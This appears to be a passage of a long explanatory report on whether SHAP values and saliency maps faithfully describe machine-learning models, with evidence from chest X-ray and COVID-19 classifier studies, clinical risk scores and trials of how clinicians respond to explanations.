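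Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that they are faithful. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but much less with measured effects in the language model. Methods that use the same gradients and baseline can easily produce the same errors.

### Two checks on SHAP from 2026

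In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested whether SHAP scores match the behaviour of models that predict house prices and wine quality. They trained 85 models for each task and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for housing and 27 for wine. They then shifted each feature by the same amount and compared the sizes of the resulting changes in the prediction with those of the SHAP scores. The average rank correlation was 0.63 for housing and 0.29 for wine, compared with about zero for random scores. In 26% of cases for wine and 6% for housing, shifting the feature with the highest score changed the prediction no more than shifting the one with the lowest.

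Correctly calculated SHAP values can produce figures like these. Take a linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ in which both features average zero, and a case with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2. The exact SHAP values are 0 and 2, because x₁ is at its average. Raising x₁ by 1 changes the output by 3, while raising x₂ by 1 changes it by only 1, so the order is reversed. SHAP measures the effect of a feature's current value compared with the background data, whereas the test measures the effect of changing that value further. LIME, which fits a simple model around the individual case, did a little better on both datasets (0.71 and 0.31), as one would expect if its scores are closer to what the test measures. Spieker and colleagues say that a failed check calls for a closer look but is not necessarily the explainer's fault. Still, the wine result should worry a lender whose customers read the top reason as the thing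 to change.

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP can identify which internal features matter in GPT-2. They trained small classifiers (probes) to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the probes. Then they increased each of 116 features and measured how GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The size of the SHAP scores correlated weakly with the size of the effects, at 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. The correlations for the direction of the effects were −0.05 and −0.16, neither clearly different from zero.

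There are two reasons to be careful with the result on direction. SHAP explained the probe, and the effects came from GPT-2, so SHAP could have been right about the probe while the probe was a poor guide to GPT-2. The averaging also matters. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is

Φⱼ = wⱼ × (average of feature j in the explained sentences − its average in the background data)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight. Both sets of sentences were random draws from the same collection, so the difference in brackets should be close to zero and its sign mostly luck. The probe's weights alone, without this factor, correlated with the direction of the effects at 0.41. SHAP scores for individual sentences also did better on direction than the averages, although their correlations were only around 0.1. Anyone who averages signed SHAP values to get a global ranking could run into the same problem.

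### Three criteria, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues built their four-region model to show that standard criteria can contradict each other. The table compares the map used above with two others on the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of each map's top two regions.

| Scores for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
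|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map ranks first on one criterion, so any two criteria rank at least one pair of maps in opposite orders. The deletion and insertion curves don't settle which map is best either, because the map in the top row has the best deletion average and the map in the middle row has the best insertion average, at 9.2.

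Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria measure different things. Every number in the table is exact, so measurement error can't explain why the criteria disagree. They disagree because a list of scores can be read in several ways. It can mean that hiding each region would lower the output by the stated amount, that the top regions are enough to produce the output, or that the output depends on them. Faithfulness requires the explanation to be accurate about the model, but the term doesn't specify which of these statements has to be accurate.

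Eight published criteria for judging explanations can each be broken down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. ROAR does not fit this scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

The argument has limits. Its example is artificial and shows that reversals can happen, but not how often. The fall from 76.68% to 0.5% on half-erased photographs also shows that some real disagreements are measurement error. Leaving the definition open doesn't make every map acceptable either, because a map from an edge detector contains no information about the model under any definition.

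### Reporting a faithfulness score

*Unifying VXAI* found 362 publications with ways of evaluating explanations and sorted them into 41 groups, so a vendor could try a dozen tests and advertise the best result without writing anything false. A claim that a method "scores 0.8 for faithfulness" therefore means little until the vendor says which inputs the test hid, what replaced them and what raises the score.

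The hospital should choose a test based on what its doctors will conclude from the map. Comprehensiveness is the relevant test if they will take a red patch to mean that the diagnosis depended on that part of the lung, and the patch should be replaced with something that looks like ordinary tissue. If they will take it to mean that the patch alone justifies the diagnosis, the hospital needs sufficiency. It should choose before seeing any results and run the test on its own classifier. It should also run the same test on a random ranking, an edge detector and a blurred copy of the vendor's map. If the blurred copy scores higher than the original, the test favors smooth maps, and the vendor's lead over a competitor may also be due to smoothness.

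## Saliency maps and SHAP on medical models

Medical researchers have run many of these tests on X-ray classifiers and clinical risk scores. Most results give doctors little reason to trust a single map or ranking, but one group used saliency maps to expose faulty COVID-19 classifiers.

### Eight saliency methods on chest X-rays

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one with 10,675 images for detecting a collapsed lung and the other with 14,863 for detecting pneumonia. Both collections came with marks around the diseased area, but the classifiers learned only from the diagnoses.

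The researchers measured how well each map matched the marks. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked area, and recall is the share of the marked area that the map highlights. The score below combines precision and recall over every brightness cut-off, and a perfect map scores 1.

| What produced the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
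| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| The average of the marks on other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| A network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average in the third row is the same picture for every patient. XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over whole regions of the image, was the only saliency method to beat it significantly. Someone who had never seen the patient's X-ray could therefore have matched or beaten the other seven methods by pointing to where the disease usually appears.

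The maps also overlapped with the disease when the classifier had random weights. For pneumonia, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation matched the marks about as well with random weights as with trained ones, and SmoothGrad matched them better with random weights.

Arun and colleagues also ran the model randomisation test. A method passed if randomising every layer changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would. XRAI failed on both collections, despite having the best overlap. Plain gradients failed for collapsed lungs but passed for pneumonia, even though the network architecture was the same, so a hospital can't assume that a result for one disease holds for another.

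Guided backpropagation passed the test on both collections. This is consistent with its failure in the original tests, because its main defect is that its maps don't depend on the final layers, and Arun and colleagues judged it using networks with random weights in every layer.

Finally, they trained the same architecture twice and compared the two networks' maps by structural similarity (SSIM). For collapsed lungs, SSIM ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI. The outlines from two networks trained to trace the collapsed lung had an SSIM of 0.976. This comparison is a little unfair to the saliency methods, because the outlining networks were trained to reproduce the same outlines, whereas two classifiers can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence. XRAI's consistency also isn't clearly a virtue, since a method whose maps change too little when the weights are random may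 be consistent because it depends heavily on the image.

Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency methods, and each failed at least one test. They recommend training a network to locate the disease when its location is needed.

### What poor overlap with a lesion means

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten common findings. All seven did worse than the radiologists, as Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'*. Grad-CAM did best of the seven, according to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of glaucoma classifiers.

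Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* explains that doctors might want such maps to see whether the model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant ones. But a map's overlap with a radiologist's marks doesn't show whether the map faithfully explains the model's decision.

Suppose a classifier correctly detects a collapsed lung, but the map highlights a chest drain instead of the pocket of air. The map may misrepresent the model, or the model may really have used the drain. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that much of a drain can lie outside the marked area. They also mention low lung volumes and the look of a portable X-ray. Either could suggest that the patient is in hospital and so more likely to have pneumonia, and neither is confined to the diseased area.

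A faithful map of a model that uses the right evidence could still get a low score. The model might be able to diagnose a collapsed lung from a short stretch of the lung's edge, while the radiologist's outline covers the whole pocket of air.

The hospital can tell these cases apart only by experimenting on the model. If painting out the drain reverses the diagnosis and painting out similar patches elsewhere doesn't, the model relied on the drain and the map was right.

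Good overlap is just as hard to interpret, because the average of other patients' marks also overlaps fairly well with the disease, even though it contains no information about the classifier.

### Tests on newer medical models

More recent tests have not overturned these findings, though most cover only a few methods. In 2025, *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* examined three-dimensional scans, which consist of many slices. A radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network. Only 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The study reports better results for its own transformer's attention maps, but those maps describe a different model, so the comparison can't show which kind of map is more faithful.

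Other researchers have assigned importance scores to parts of the body instead of pixels. In *LAYER*, Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025) studied a model that detects a type of muscle pain in ultrasound scans of the lower back. They hid one of six tissue layers at a time and recorded the change in the model's output. Doctors can understand these scores more easily because each one measures the effect of hiding a named tissue.

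The method beat Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on insertion and deletion tests. This was expected because those tests, like the method, hide tissue layers and measure the output. After randomisation, the average score fell from 0.125 to 0.0000845. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the scores depend on what the model learned, but smaller scores alone are weak evidence for this. A random network whose output barely varies would produce tiny scores for every layer, and the layers could still rank in the same order.

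The ranking also depended on whether the scores were adjusted for layer volume. In ordinary ultrasound images, the deep fascial membrane had the highest score, at 0.420, and muscle came second at 0.279. Dividing each score by the layer's volume put skin first and muscle last. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures how much the whole layer matters and the second how much each unit of its volume matters.

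Hospitals may need to compress a model to run it on ordinary computers. Angelakis tested this on a small transformer that builds its own map, storing its main weights as 8-bit integers. The diagnosis stayed the same in 99.98% of nearly a million test predictions. Across 3,600 maps, an average of 97% of the patches in the top tenth stayed there. Compression therefore changed the maps little, but this does not show that they were faithful beforehand. Disease was not marked on the images, and Angelakis does not claim that the maps locate it.

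Researchers still tend to trust how a saliency map looks over a test of its faithfulness. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, a 2024 study, tested a chest X-ray classifier on images showing only the regions that a map ranked highest. Grad-CAM scored 0.594 and XRAI 0.610, while a random mask scored 0.683. Because Grad-CAM and XRAI had produced the more focused maps, the study advised caution about the test. That may be right, since partly hidden X-rays are unnatural inputs, but a map that looks focused is not necessarily faithful.

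### How saliency maps helped expose COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported classifiers that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the classifiers were relying on shortcuts rather than signs of the disease. Many of the training sets took all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In an article by the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021), Janizek warned that a model can learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

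They trained a network on data of this kind. The 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital. On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the network lost half of its predictive performance. Simpler models did no better. The drop remained when they counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so mild cases with normal-looking lungs could not explain it.

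They then computed saliency maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the image's edges, the shoulders and the laterality markers, which are letters showing the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the two sources.

A second method, a generative network trained to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, pointed to some of the same features. The network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added and removed laterality markers.

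DeGrave and colleagues tested the classifier directly by swapping the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more. In another image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. This raised the odds about 700-fold, and only four of 1,000 random patches raised them more.

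In the control, editing the markers and shoulders had a much larger effect than almost any other edit of the same kind, so the effect didn't come merely from making the X-ray unnatural. The conclusion that the classifier used these features therefore doesn't depend on the maps being faithful, since the researchers used the maps only to decide where to look.

DeGrave and colleagues make a stronger claim for their saliency maps, that methods like expected gradients are guaranteed to highlight important pixels and not unimportant ones. But the guarantee against highlighting unimportant pixels covers only those that the model never uses for any image. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that scores from such methods can't guarantee how the model responds to a marker in a particular X-ray.

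Still, the study is a good argument for using attributions. Testing a model at another hospital may miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a classifier could exploit it and still do fairly well on new data. If a map highlights the shoulders, researchers can test whether the model relies on positioning.

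Without an experiment to test it, a saliency map supports only a guess about what a model relies on. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found maps that highlighted heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations, and concluded only that these were "possibly" shortcuts.

Some shortcuts have no specific location that a saliency map could highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether positive and negative images differed in sharpness or contrast. It used classifiers designed to detect only one of these properties, so if a classifier could tell the two groups apart, the dataset contained that shortcut. One popular COVID-19 dataset contained both shortcuts, while three datasets assembled by medical professionals contained neither. If a model relied on sharpness, its saliency map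 might highlight the ribs or the edge of the lung, which could wrongly reassure a radiologist.

### How stable SHAP rankings are in clinical risk scores

Risk scores for conditions such as sepsis usually take blood tests, vital signs and age as inputs, and researchers commonly explain them with SHAP. In a typical case, *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction* trained a model to predict which children with sepsis would die, then ranked its features by average absolute SHAP value. The study warns against interpreting the scores as causal or protective effects. It also fixed the random seed for every step, so it doesn't show whether training with a different seed would produce the same ranking.

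Other studies have found that feature rankings can change a great deal. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) trained many models on random resamples of the Framingham heart disease data. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure were the two most important features in one model but ranked at the bottom in some of the others.

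Correlated measurements are a common cause of differences in SHAP rankings between equally good models. *The Attribution Impossibility* measured this effect with 50 models trained on breast tumour data. The table shows how often the SHAP ranking of two features reversed between models. A rate of 50% would mean the order was random.

| Pair of tumour measurements | Correlation | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
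| Largest perimeter and largest area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Average concavity and average concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Largest radius and largest perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Average radius and average perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |

Each ranking may be faithful to the model it describes, but it is a mistake to treat it as a finding about tumours. Whether a single model ranks perimeter above area depends mostly on the random seed.

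A doctor may not mind which of two such measurements ranks higher, since both describe the tumour's size. Adding their SHAP values would often give a more stable answer. In the earlier example with two identical records of missed payments, the scores were (2, 0), (0, 2) or (4, −2) depending on the model, but their sum was always 2.

SHAP rankings are stable in some medical models. *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions*, which predicts lasting nerve pain after shingles, recalculated SHAP importance over 100 random splits of the data. Age and two measures based on blood cell counts stayed on top, and age's share of the total importance varied by about 2% of its value. In *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, five features stayed in the top five in at least 98 of 100 random resamples of 165 children.

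Such figures are more reassuring if the researchers retrained the model each time. If they only explained the same model on a different sample of patients, they tested the stability of an average and learned nothing about the next version of the model. Clear gaps between the features' scores are also reassuring. *Explainable artificial intelligence for personalized prognosis in pancreatic cancer* notes that features with similar scores may swap ranks when the model is retrained, even with all the training settings fixed.

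Results between these extremes are easy to overstate. *Machine Learning for Sensor Analytics* predicted blood glucose with six types of model and compared SHAP rankings across training periods. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.49 for XGBoost to 0.68 for CatBoost, which the study calls reasonable stability. Correlations of this size mean that roughly two thirds to three quarters of feature pairs keep their order. The top five features, which included the latest glucose readings and the insulin still active in the body, were more consistent and made medical sense. The ranking could therefore support the claim that recent glucose matters, but not that the ninth feature matters more than the twelfth.

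Changing the explanation method can alter a feature ranking more than retraining the model does. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. The highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.11. According to the study, the methods disagree because they measure different things, and reporting only one gives doctors a partial picture. Reporting all three would reveal the disagreement, but doctors would still need to know what each method measures.

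### When a useful feature is not a sign of illness

Even a stable and faithful score can mislead a doctor about the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) shows this with suppressor variables, which have no association with the disease but improve the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. In one example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since blood pressure normally rises with age, the model may need a patient's age to determine whether the pressure is too high.

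*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) presents the smallest version of the problem, which has two features. The first is the signal plus a disturbance, and the second is the disturbance alone. Weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal exactly.

Now put blood pressure and age into this model. Suppose a healthy young patient has a pressure of 110, the disease adds 20, and old age adds another 20. The disease is equally common in young and old patients. The model calculates

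risk score = blood pressure − 110 − normal rise for age

where the normal rise is 0 for a young patient and 20 for an old one. The score is 20 for everyone with the disease and 0 for everyone without it. If the four types of patient are equally common, the average score is 10, and the marginal SHAP values are as follows.

| Patient | Blood pressure | Risk score | SHAP for blood pressure | SHAP for age |
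|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 110 | 0 | −20 | +10 |
| Young, ill | 130 | 20 | 0 | +10 |
| Old, healthy | 130 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Old, ill | 150 | 20 | +20 | −10 |

The young patient who is ill has blood pressure that is abnormal for their age, and youth itself is unrelated to the disease. Yet the explanation gives blood pressure a score of zero and attributes all of the raised risk to youth. A doctor could easily conclude that being young is a sign of the disease and that this patient's blood pressure is irrelevant.

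The scores still describe the model correctly. Changing only the age field from young to old would lower the model's output for the ill patient from 20 to 0. Actual ageing would not change the output, because it would also raise the patient's blood pressure by 20, and the two changes would cancel.

Conditional SHAP still has the problem, since it gives this patient's age and blood pressure 5 points each. Wilming and colleagues prove that gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and several other methods can also give suppressors nonzero scores.

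Removal tests would not reveal a mistake either, because the model's accuracy depends on age. With both features, it classifies every patient correctly. With blood pressure alone, no model could classify more than 75% correctly, because half of the patients have a pressure of 130, and only half of those are ill. An attribution that gives age a high score would therefore do well on the test.

This also affects bias audits. Haufe and colleagues point out that a high score for a protected characteristic doesn't show that the model uses it as evidence about the outcome. The model may use the characteristic to remove its influence from other features, as it does with age here. If the hospital deleted age to make the model look fairer, the model would start to confuse healthy old patients with young ones who are ill.

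Haufe and colleagues propose that for purposes such as checking a model against medical knowledge, a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. One method, Pattern, meets this condition for the blood pressure model by measuring how each feature varies with the model's output. Across the four types of patient, age has a covariance of zero with the risk score and blood pressure has a covariance of 100, so Pattern gives a nonzero score only to blood pressure.

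But a developer who relied on Pattern to find out which inputs the model needs would wrongly delete age. Pattern shows which measurements go with high risk, while SHAP shows how the model uses its inputs. A simpler model would not prevent people from confusing the two, since this model is already a one-line formula and a doctor could misread its weight of −1 for age in the same way. To find out whether age is a sign of the disease, the doctor has to compare how often young and old patients have it.

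## What clinicians do when shown an explanation

Supporters of explanations often argue that they act as a safeguard, because doctors who can see why a model reached its output will notice a bad reason and overrule it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, describes this as the theoretical case for explainable AI in high-stakes medicine. Whether the safeguard works depends on what doctors do with the explanation, so tests on models alone cannot settle the question.

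### A trial with deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the safeguard on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

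Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. A randomly chosen 226 clinicians also saw a heat map with each prediction, and the other 231 did not.

One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says researchers trained this model to predict age and presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia model. Its heat maps highlighted bones outside the lungs.

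Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased models (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat or not at all. Even at the top of that range, about 4 points of the loss would remain.

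The age model's maps seem to have been accurate, since they highlighted bones, where one would expect a model to find signs of age. A faithful map is supposed to be most useful in this situation, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A more faithful saliency method would not give them that understanding.

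### Trials that found a benefit

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. They asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles, first with a classifier's diagnosis and then with an explanation added. The explanation named a visual sign that dermatologists use and marked where it appeared. Average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9% with the diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

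The explanations took some effort to read. Eye tracking showed that when the dermatologists agreed with the classifier, their gaze stopped 16.7 times per image with explanations, up from 14.2 without them. When they disagreed, it stopped 22.7 times, up from 19.6. They disagreed with the classifier in 95 of 753 diagnoses with explanations, down from 109 without them.

Some of the gain could have come from seeing the same images a second time. The result is also weak evidence about saliency maps in general, because the classifier had learned its explanations from dermatologists' annotations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an earlier experiment on a similar system, found that explanations raised confidence and trust, but the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

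In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026) tested SHAP on clinical records and blood tests. Twenty physicians, half of them lung cancer specialists, predicted whether immunotherapy would control a patient's cancer. Each judged ten patients unaided, then again with a model's prediction and SHAP plots. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, and the physicians recognised 87% of the patients whose cancer the treatment controlled, up from 72%.

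This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the treatment controlled the cancer in 65 of the 100 patients, and a physician who predicted success every time would also have been right 65% of the time. The physicians' accuracy rose because they predicted success more often. The reported figures imply that they recognised only about 24% of the patients whose cancer was not controlled, down from about 29%.

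The physicians followed 74.5% of the model's correct suggestions and nearly as large a share of its incorrect ones (72.2% among specialists and 63.6% among non-specialists). Similarly, in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians went along with the system 86% of the time on average, and the more experienced ones did so more often.

In Prelaj and colleagues' trial, agreement between specialists and non-specialists rose from 0.11 to 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two doctors who have read the same output will tend to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion is a less useful check.

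### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Prelaj and colleagues never showed physicians the prediction without SHAP, so their trial can't show whether the SHAP plots contributed anything. Three other experiments separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with and without SmoothGrad maps. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. The explanations compared parts of each image with images from the training data. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses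 with explanations based on Shapley values.

| Task and measure | No AI | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Age of a fetus, average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Insulin dose, average error | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

The average result was better with the explanation each time, but the difference was never statistically significant. The last two experiments had only eight or ten clinicians, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

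Nicolson and colleagues also measured trust, speed and reliance separately. They call reliance appropriate when a clinician follows the model where it is closer to the truth than the clinician, and ignores it where it is further away. With explanations, the share of appropriate decisions rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, and the time per image rose from 17.2 to 19.6 seconds. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5. None of these changes was significant, although the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly.

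Under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance in this experiment. With explanations, the clinicians wrongly ignored the model more than twice as often as they wrongly followed it. They would have done better by always accepting its estimate, because its average error was only 9.4 days.

Explanations can also save time. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists screened photographs for diabetic eye disease. Explanations added little to their accuracy but made their decisions significantly faster. The extra speed is useful if the explanation helps the doctor find a lesion, but a doctor could also decide faster by checking less.

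### When more trust helps

*Proto-Caps* describes an experiment in which six radiologists assessed lung nodules. Explanations made them more accurate when the model was right and more likely to make a mistake when it was wrong. If explanations simply persuade people, their overall effect depends on how accurate the model is.

Suppose a doctor working alone is right with probability d, and the model is right with probability m, independently of the doctor. The doctor adopts the model's answer in a share r of cases, whether it is right or wrong, and uses their own judgement in the rest. The doctor's accuracy is then

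(1 − r)d + rm

Suppose an explanation increases a doctor's trust in a model by the same amount whether or not the model is accurate, so that the doctor follows it in 90% of cases instead of 70%. In the remaining cases, the doctor relies on their own judgment and is right 75% of the time. If the model is right 80% of the time, the explanation raises the doctor's overall accuracy by 1 point, from 78.5% to 79.5%. If the model is right only 50% of the time, the explanation lowers it by 5 points, from 57.5% to 52.5%.

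A useful explanation would make the doctor follow correct outputs more often and wrong ones less often. If these rates change by Δ₁ and Δ₂, accuracy changes by

m(1 − d)Δ₁ − (1 − m)dΔ₂

For the better model, raising both rates by 10 points adds only half a point to accuracy, while raising the first and lowering the second by 10 points each adds 3.5. If a trial reports only a rise in trust, readers can't tell which of these changes occurred.

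An explanation can raise clinicians' trust even when it is invented. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (2023), Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues asked 32 physicians to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients before and after receiving advice. The physicians believed that the advice came from two AI systems, but for any given patient both gave the same predefined figure. One also showed a chart of influential factors, whose values the researchers had generated at random.

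Months later, the physicians who remembered the systems gave the one with charts a median of 7 out of 10 for trust and the other a 4. But the charts had not made them follow the advice more closely. Laxar and colleagues measured this with

weight on advice = (initial rating − final rating) / (initial rating − advice)

which is 0 for a physician who ignores the advice and 1 for one who accepts it fully. The median was 0.31 with charts and 0.35 without, and the difference was not significant. So asking doctors whether they trust a system shows neither whether its explanations are true nor how much the doctors rely on it.

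Other studies have found trust, confidence and accuracy moving apart:

- Kidney specialists and obstetricians in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) became more confident but not significantly more accurate.
- Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave radiographers heat maps and AI diagnoses. Accuracy generally improved, except when the AI was wrong, yet the participants' trust fell.
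- In Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan's *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), high confidence scores from an AI made 28 breast cancer professionals trust it more and diagnose less accurately.

### Vignettes and unchecked explanations

These experiments differ from ordinary care in ways that could bias the results in either direction. A doctor reading a vignette can't examine the patient again or order another test, which might expose a wrong output. But a doctor on a busy ward may have less time to study a heat map. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial each saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to learn where a model fails. Half of the predictions in that trial came from biased models, whereas a hospital's model may rarely be wrong, which could make its doctors less watchful.

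Some trials can't test whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

A trial can also show that doctors like an explanation even if no one has checked that it describes the model. This is less of a concern for Prelaj and colleagues' trial because their model was a logistic regression. SHAP can describe such a model accurately if it explains the weighted sum from which the model calculates its probability.

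In their insulin trial, He and colleagues adjusted the explanations to agree with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's glucose had risen after a cut in insulin, and the original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose. The researchers added a constraint that made the effect positive in the explanation, as a doctor would expect, but they did not change the model that recommended the dose. If the model really had responded to the combination in the wrong way, the constraint would have hidden a fault that doctors needed to see.

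He and colleagues then gave clinicians faulty explanations for ten cases by shuffling the features and their scores, without telling them. The system's benefit, measured by combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. Clinicians evidently paid attention to the explanations. But the researchers had made sure the faulty ones looked medically wrong, so the experiment shows that doctors respond to implausible explanations, not that they would notice a plausible one that misdescribes the model.

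### What medical-device regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. US law doesn't count decision-support software as a device if it meets four criteria, as the law firm McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* explains. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation. This exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so an X-ray classifier can't qualify by adding a heat map.

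The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on the exemption with a revised version on 6 January 2026, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *FDA updates two digital health final guidance documents* describes the new version as more practical about what developers should disclose. The new guidance prioritizes the information most relevant to the decision and warns against overloading clinicians.

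For AI that counts as a device, the main document is the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It covers usability evaluation and includes an example model card, a short summary of a model and its performance. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the FDA wants users and others to understand a device's logic and how to interpret its outputs. The FDA has listed a final version among its planned guidance, but such guidance is nonbinding, so it can't require manufacturers to supply saliency maps or SHAP values.

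European law doesn't prescribe attributions either. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires instructions that state a device's purpose, performance and remaining risks, but has no specific rule on explaining individual outputs. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that users of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Manufacturers must describe a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". Under the Act, the people overseeing such a system should also be able to override it and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it.

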